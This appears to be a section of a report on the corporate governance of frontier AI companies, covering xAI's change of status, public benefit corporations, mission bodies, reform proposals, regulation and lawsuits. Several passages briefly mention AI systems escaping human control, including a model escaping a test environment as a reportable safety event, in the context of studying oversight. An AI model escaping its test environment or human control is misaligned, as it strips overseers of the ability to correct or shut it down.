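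xAI had also begun powering its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines, to the anger of some people living nearby. Directors of a Nevada benefit corporation must consider the local environment, but keeping the status would not have let those neighbors sue. Apart from the company itself, only a director, certain large shareholders or someone named in the company's articles or bylaws can bring such a case.

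In 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI. Musk then dissolved xAI as a separate company and renamed it SpaceXAI, according to Черников's *Илон Маск ликвидировал xAI*, which values the combined business at $1.25 trillion. One division of a much larger company now makes the decisions about xAI's models, and it has no separate board to weigh a public purpose.

### Published safety commitments before and after

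xAI published more detailed safety commitments after it gave up its benefit status than before. In its first 14 months it had the general purpose required by Nevada law but no published policy on dangerous abilities. On May 21, 2024, twelve days after the change, it joined 15 other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. These voluntary commitments included publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025.

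xAI published a draft that month, but it covered only future models. The company promised a revised version within three months and took about six. The August 2025 version set numerical limits, such as a rule that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests in tests. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework whether or not they are PBCs.

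There is little reason to think that dropping the status made xAI more careful. Governments began asking for these documents in 2024, and xAI probably would have written them with or without the status. A better document also doesn't prove better conduct, since xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without publishing a safety report. Companies with other structures had similar lapses that year. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation, and OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report.

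### Two companies founded by former OpenAI leaders

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI in 2024, after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence that year, and Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Gioino notes that neither company adopted a mission body.

Neither founder appears to have explained that choice publicly. Safe Superintelligence came closest in its founding announcement, which said that its business model left safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it would have no product launches to rush. Under this plan the company faces no pressure from customers, but it still depends on investors willing to wait.

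Murati set up Thinking Machines as a PBC. Press reports in 2025 said that her board vote outweighed those of all the other directors combined, which would prevent them from removing her as OpenAI's board removed Altman. That voting power would not stop employees from leaving, and a group left in January 2026.

These two cases fit Fried and Reiter's prediction that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. But they are weak evidence that Sutskever and Murati rejected the idea because of what happened at OpenAI, since most founders want control of their companies and most investors prefer a familiar structure.

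### DeepMind and xAI as a comparison group

Comparing these companies with OpenAI and Anthropic cannot show how much difference a mission body makes, because neither company lost one that had been working. DeepMind's ethics board never exercised any publicly known power, and xAI had only a duty that its own directors and shareholders could enforce. The companies also differ in other important ways. For example, Google can fund AI research from its advertising profits, so it has less need to please new investors.

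Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because "unguarded" competitors will rush to take any profitable opportunity those companies give up. In 2026, Anthropic cited its competitors when it withdrew its promise to pause. Google DeepMind, which has no mission body, had written in its 2025 framework that one company's security measures would be worth much less if others did not adopt them. The two companies may have reasoned alike because Anthropic's trust had little influence, or because competition from companies like Google left even a committed board with few attractive choices, and their public statements don't show which.

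## Arguments about divided mandates and proposals for reform

Critics of divided mandates mostly doubt that a company can stick to its mission when doing so costs a lot of money. Defenders claim only that the right structure gives willing leaders room to refuse profit. Most proposed reforms are meant to make such refusals more likely, while outside regulation is meant to reduce the public's dependence on them.

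### Drift while the documents stay the same

The 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that a mission-led AI company will move toward profit even if nobody amends its charter. Its premises are that a young company has to pay scarce engineers and computing suppliers partly in shares, that owning shares makes them favor profitable risks, and that a mission body cannot stop them from withdrawing their labor or computing power.

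Hart and Zingales, the economists who named amoral drift, suggested protective charter terms, unequal voting rights and foundation-style boards, all of which take power from shareholders. The chapter argues in response that AI companies "may have solved for the wrong variable", because the pressure comes from people the companies cannot replace.

The events of November 2023 at OpenAI strongly support the claim that a mission body cannot make employees stay. Paying staff in shares has become less necessary, since Anthropic had $131 billion in cash even before its listing and could replace some share pay with cash, though it would still have to compete with companies that offer both. Engineers also do not always favor profit. Google's employees brought down its AI council for ethical reasons, and Rosie Campbell signed the letter supporting Altman out of concern for safety.

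The chapter's prediction that governance tools "will continue to fail" is too strong, since OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models at least twice without any reported revolt by staff or suppliers. But drift can be hard to see in a company's founding documents. Anthropic kept its public purpose and its trust when it withdrew its promise to pause. That promise was in a voluntary policy that the board could change by itself.

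Competition adds to the pressure. Engineers who doubt the warnings about AI can work for a less careful company that pays more, and investors can fund it too. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that they resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest" despite their different structures. The pattern is real, but "any" overstates it, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at considerable financial risk.

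### Tallarita on the limits of corporate governance

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in a *Harvard Business Review* article soon after Altman's return. According to Matteo Gatti's 2024 review for Jotwell, Tallarita argues that a company with an airtight commitment to forgo profits would raise less money than a competitor with a vaguer one, because investors want profits. Even if it raised enough, another company could hire its leaders and engineers and use their knowledge without the same constraints. Tallarita compares Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and OpenAI's staff with buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders.

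Tallarita also draws on the economics of incomplete contracts. No contract can cover every event, so corporate governance gives somebody the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. That right is of little use if an AI system has escaped human control, because even a well-intentioned board with full authority may be unable to switch it off. Tallarita therefore concludes that corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", as quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). He wants extraordinary legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation.

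The claim about investors fits the evidence fairly well. OpenAI raised billions of dollars under generous profit caps, but removed the caps when it needed much more money. Anthropic's investors accepted weak voting rights, but its directors are always allowed to consider profit. In both cases investors tolerated a commitment that might never cost them much. The point about hiring is also convincing, as long as competitors have no similar constraints.

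The argument about uncontrollable AI is weaker, because a government could not switch off such a system either. The risk of losing control is a reason to act early, but a board can also do that. The government's advantage is that it can make competitors act at the same time.

Tallarita thinks boards matter. He recommends directors with "cognitive distance", meaning that they see AI's risks differently from the people who build it, and suggests that OpenAI's old board may have had too many AI experts. This complicates the case for adding safety specialists to Anthropic's trust. Specialists can spot a missing test result but may share the developers' assumptions, so a board needs both specialists and members with more distance.

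He also suggests making safety profitable. That could work when customers suffer the harm themselves. A bank, for example, will not knowingly buy a model that leaks its passwords. The approach works less well when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, such as those who lose power after an attack on the grid.

After Musk first sued OpenAI, *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (Tallarita, 2024) argued that the case showed how hard it is to make a social purpose enforceable. The later trial, which was decided only on timing, supports this.

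### The case for discretion

Defenders of these structures can accept most of this and still think them worthwhile. They assume that some leaders will give up money to protect the public. In an ordinary company, shareholders might sue those leaders, replace them or sell the company to somebody less careful. A public benefit duty and protected board seats reduce these threats, so those leaders can refuse profit and keep their jobs.

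In slides for a class on corporate AI law, Gadinis (2026) similarly treats corporate form as a way to distribute authority over safety decisions without determining what those decisions should be. He adds that directors' duty of oversight requires them to pay attention but not to reach any particular conclusion, and that securities law requires candor but not any particular safety policy.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best example of this freedom in use, although an ordinary board could probably have refused too.

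Discretion also protects directors who choose profit. It can help careful leaders act but cannot force others to, and nobody knows in advance whether the next chief executive will be careful. A mission body is therefore most useful for choosing future directors well and giving them the information they need.

### Research on public benefit corporations

Research on PBCs mostly concerns how they raise money. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, assembled data on every Delaware PBC and found that they raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations. The higher rate alone does not show that the legal form attracts investors, because founders who choose it may differ in other ways.

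Their evidence on investors' preferences is more informative. When venture capital firms raised funds with a social aim, they invested more in PBCs, and they invested less in them after states adopted policies against social and environmental investing. Some investors evidently value the form. But *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021), an earlier study of investment in PBCs, concluded that PBC status may be only a secondary factor in venture capital firms' decisions. Both findings can be true if a minority of investors look for PBCs and the rest do not mind them.

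Investors who care about a company's mission may also negotiate their own protections for it. For the 2021 report *Legal Innovation in Impact Investing*, the industry group Impact Capital Managers and a law firm surveyed the group's members and interviewed some of them about the legal tools they used to protect a company's social impact. These investors specialize in companies with a social mission, so their contracts are a poor guide to what an ordinary technology investor would accept.

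None of this research shows that PBC status makes directors refuse profit. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what value the PBC law still provides now that Delaware has made it easier for shareholders to abandon the form, and whether its benefits can survive in a listed company. *Amoral Drift* reports very little public litigation against directors over a company's purpose, but its source dates from 2022. The main lawsuits over Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have relied on contract, charity, unfair competition and nuisance law rather than a PBC's balancing duty.

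The findings also apply poorly to the largest AI companies. Dorff and colleagues expected investment in PBCs to remain concentrated in smaller, newly formed companies for some time. A startup that needs $5 million can look for a few investors who share its aims, but Anthropic, which raised more than $100 billion in November 2026, had to appeal to investors of every kind. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) studied listed PBCs, which are a closer match, but Anthropic's value far exceeds theirs. It was about to become the most valuable PBC when it listed, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

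### Reforms inside the companies

One proposed reform is for companies to publish the agreements that define these oversight powers. Secrecy kept outsiders from judging Anthropic's trust for three years, and it still makes the authority of OpenAI's safety committee unclear. Publication would do little commercial harm, since companies can redact sensitive details. It would not strengthen a weak power, but investors, employees and officials could see the weakness and press for a change.

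Directors who serve only on the mission body would not have to judge their own decisions, as people on both of OpenAI's boards may have to. Observer seats like Zico Kolter's can keep these directors informed. One or two of them can raise concerns, but they would need a majority on the safety committee to be sure of winning a vote there.

**Independent staff and lawyers.** A mission body with its own staff could check what managers report. OpenAI's nonprofit apparently had nobody to do this in September 2026. Not For Private Gain also calls for OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. Separate lawyers matter most in a dispute with the company, because the company's lawyers represent the company.

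The direct cost would be small. If OpenAI's safety committee hired 20 people at $1 million a year each, the total would be $20 million a year, less than two days of revenue from the model in the earlier example. The more serious drawbacks are slower decisions, a greater risk of leaks and competition for a small number of qualified people.

One proposed reform would require managers to report certain safety events to directors or trustees without being asked. Examples include a model's escape from a test environment or a disagreement over whether it had crossed a danger threshold. A developer may investigate hundreds of minor incidents, and part-time directors could not read all the reports, so this reform depends on having staff to sort them.

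**Protected reporting by employees.** Employees often see a problem before directors do, but may fear losing their jobs or shares if they report it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) goes further than a company hotline like OpenAI's. As enacted in 2025, it protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report serious dangers. It also requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with directors every quarter. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them takes time. Legal protection is more valuable than a company policy because managers cannot withdraw it.

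**Fixed funding.** A mission body that must ask the company for money may hesitate to challenge it. An endowment invested in assets other than the company's shares would prevent this. If the endowment held company shares, a costly safety decision would also shrink the mission body's budget. The drawback of a secure budget is that it also protects ineffective trustees.

**Limits on removal.** Magnum removed three Ben & Jerry's directors by changing the eligibility rules, and a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can end its trust. A company could instead allow trustees to be removed only if a court found misconduct. But it would then be hard to dismiss honest trustees with terrible judgment, who could harm both investors and the mission, as Fried and Reiter warn guardians can. As a compromise, shareholders could remove trustees only after a delay of several months and a published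 explanation. This would give trustees time to finish a dispute over a particular model, but they could not stay indefinitely against the wishes of almost everyone else.

Independent staff and automatic reporting are probably the most useful of these reforms. The boards in the earlier cases often lacked information more than authority, and neither reform requires investors to give up votes.

### Changing who gains from a risky decision

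*Amoral Drift* suggests changing how companies pay employees and investors. An AI company could give staff shares after three years, with the number depending on whether the company had met its safety goals. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that whoever measures it gains great influence over pay, and that some dangers may appear only after employees have received their shares. It proposes an independent referee modeled on Anthropic's trust. Employees who lose shares when an accident becomes known also have a reason to keep quiet, which would undermine protected reporting.

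The chapter also describes two unusual forms of debt. One does not have to be repaid if the company meets its social goals. The other pays low interest but converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Because conversion would reduce existing shareholders' stakes, they would have a reason to defend the mission. According to the chapter itself, few investors would buy enough of this debt to pay for frontier AI. The contract would also have to define abandonment clearly enough for a court to recognize it.

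More ambitious proposals would change who owns or governs the companies. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) favors placing AI under various purpose trusts that would rank profit below public aims. Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes giving employees and the public more say in trade-offs between safety and innovation. Either approach would reduce investors' control but would leave open who pays for computing power and who chooses the public's representatives.

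Gatti mentions letting affected groups sue or appoint directors with a veto over sensitive matters. People who depend on the power grid in the earlier example could then challenge a release, although they might also sue over decisions that turned out to be harmless. Gatti also raises the more basic difficulty that the corporate lawyers who draft such terms work for managers or investors, so someone else has to represent the public when companies write the rules.

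### What outside enforcement adds

Officials and courts can impose duties on a company whether or not its board wants them.

| Enforcer | What it can require | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general who oversee charities | OpenAI's compliance with the restructuring agreements, and proper use of the Foundation's powers | No charity controls Anthropic, Google or SpaceX's AI division |
| California, under SB 53 | A published safety framework, and compliance with it | Each company writes its own framework |
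| The European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | Access to evaluate general-purpose models, and restrictions on their sale in the EU | Models still in research may fall outside the law |
| Courts hearing private lawsuits | An order to stop an unlawful practice | The case may take years, and the plaintiffs may lose |

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the company in the example would earn from its model in about two hours. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could fine a provider much more, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lévesque cites Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that alone is about $1 billion. That fine would cancel out everything the company earned by releasing the model three months early.

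Even a small fine can matter if the violation also damages a company's reputation or leads to other lawsuits. But SB 53 makes internal governance more important, because directors who approve a weaker framework leave the state less to enforce.

Legal liability can also influence directors who care only about profit. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) treats corporate liability and managers' duties as ways to hold AI companies accountable from outside. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, draws lessons for regulation and companies' own governance from society's long experience of companies developing technologies that could do both great good and massive harm.

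### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm and no reliable way to control their systems. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include developing artificial general intelligence and letting AI improve itself. No court had ruled on the claims by November 13, when Bot Mutiny published its report.

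The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's amended stock market filing, which acknowledges that a catastrophic AI accident might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. Such warnings help protect Anthropic from lawsuits by its investors, but if they also lead to expensive lawsuits from the public, companies may become less candid about danger.

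The suit applies the same legal theory to PBCs, ordinary companies and a nonprofit, so a win would reduce the advantage of less careful competitors, at least among these defendants. But the case looks hard to win, partly because a judge would have to decide which research to stop and how to tell whether the defendants had complied. California law also requires private plaintiffs in such cases, though not the state's attorney general, to show that they lost money or property.

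Another lawsuit, from September, makes the opposite complaint, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A board can pause its own company's development without breaking antitrust law, but agreeing with competitors to pause is legally risky. A law requiring all of them to pause would avoid that problem.

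### What regulators and boards can each do

A regulator with the right legal powers can make every competitor follow the same rule, demand evidence under threat of a fine, and intervene when a company's managers, directors and shareholders all agree on a dangerous course. Employees cannot escape the rule by moving to another company it covers. If Microsoft had faced the same safety requirements as OpenAI in 2023, its offer to hire OpenAI's staff would have threatened those requirements less, though the offer could still have saved Altman's career.

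A board can act on weaker evidence than a regulator, which usually needs a statute, a procedure and evidence that will survive a court challenge. A board can delay a model without first proving a legal violation, and it can decide overnight using information too dangerous to publish. It can also replace a chief executive it no longer trusts or turn down lawful business.

A board can also refuse government demands. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over uses of AI that officials wanted to keep available. If the government had made every safety decision, the company could not have objected. But a board that answers to nobody outside the company is also free to abandon its principles.

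In its 2026 public benefit report, Anthropic says one of its goals is for AI safety to become "a universal practice backstopped by law". Such a law would make the trust's work easier, because directors who wanted a delay would no longer have to explain why their company should stop while its competitors continued.
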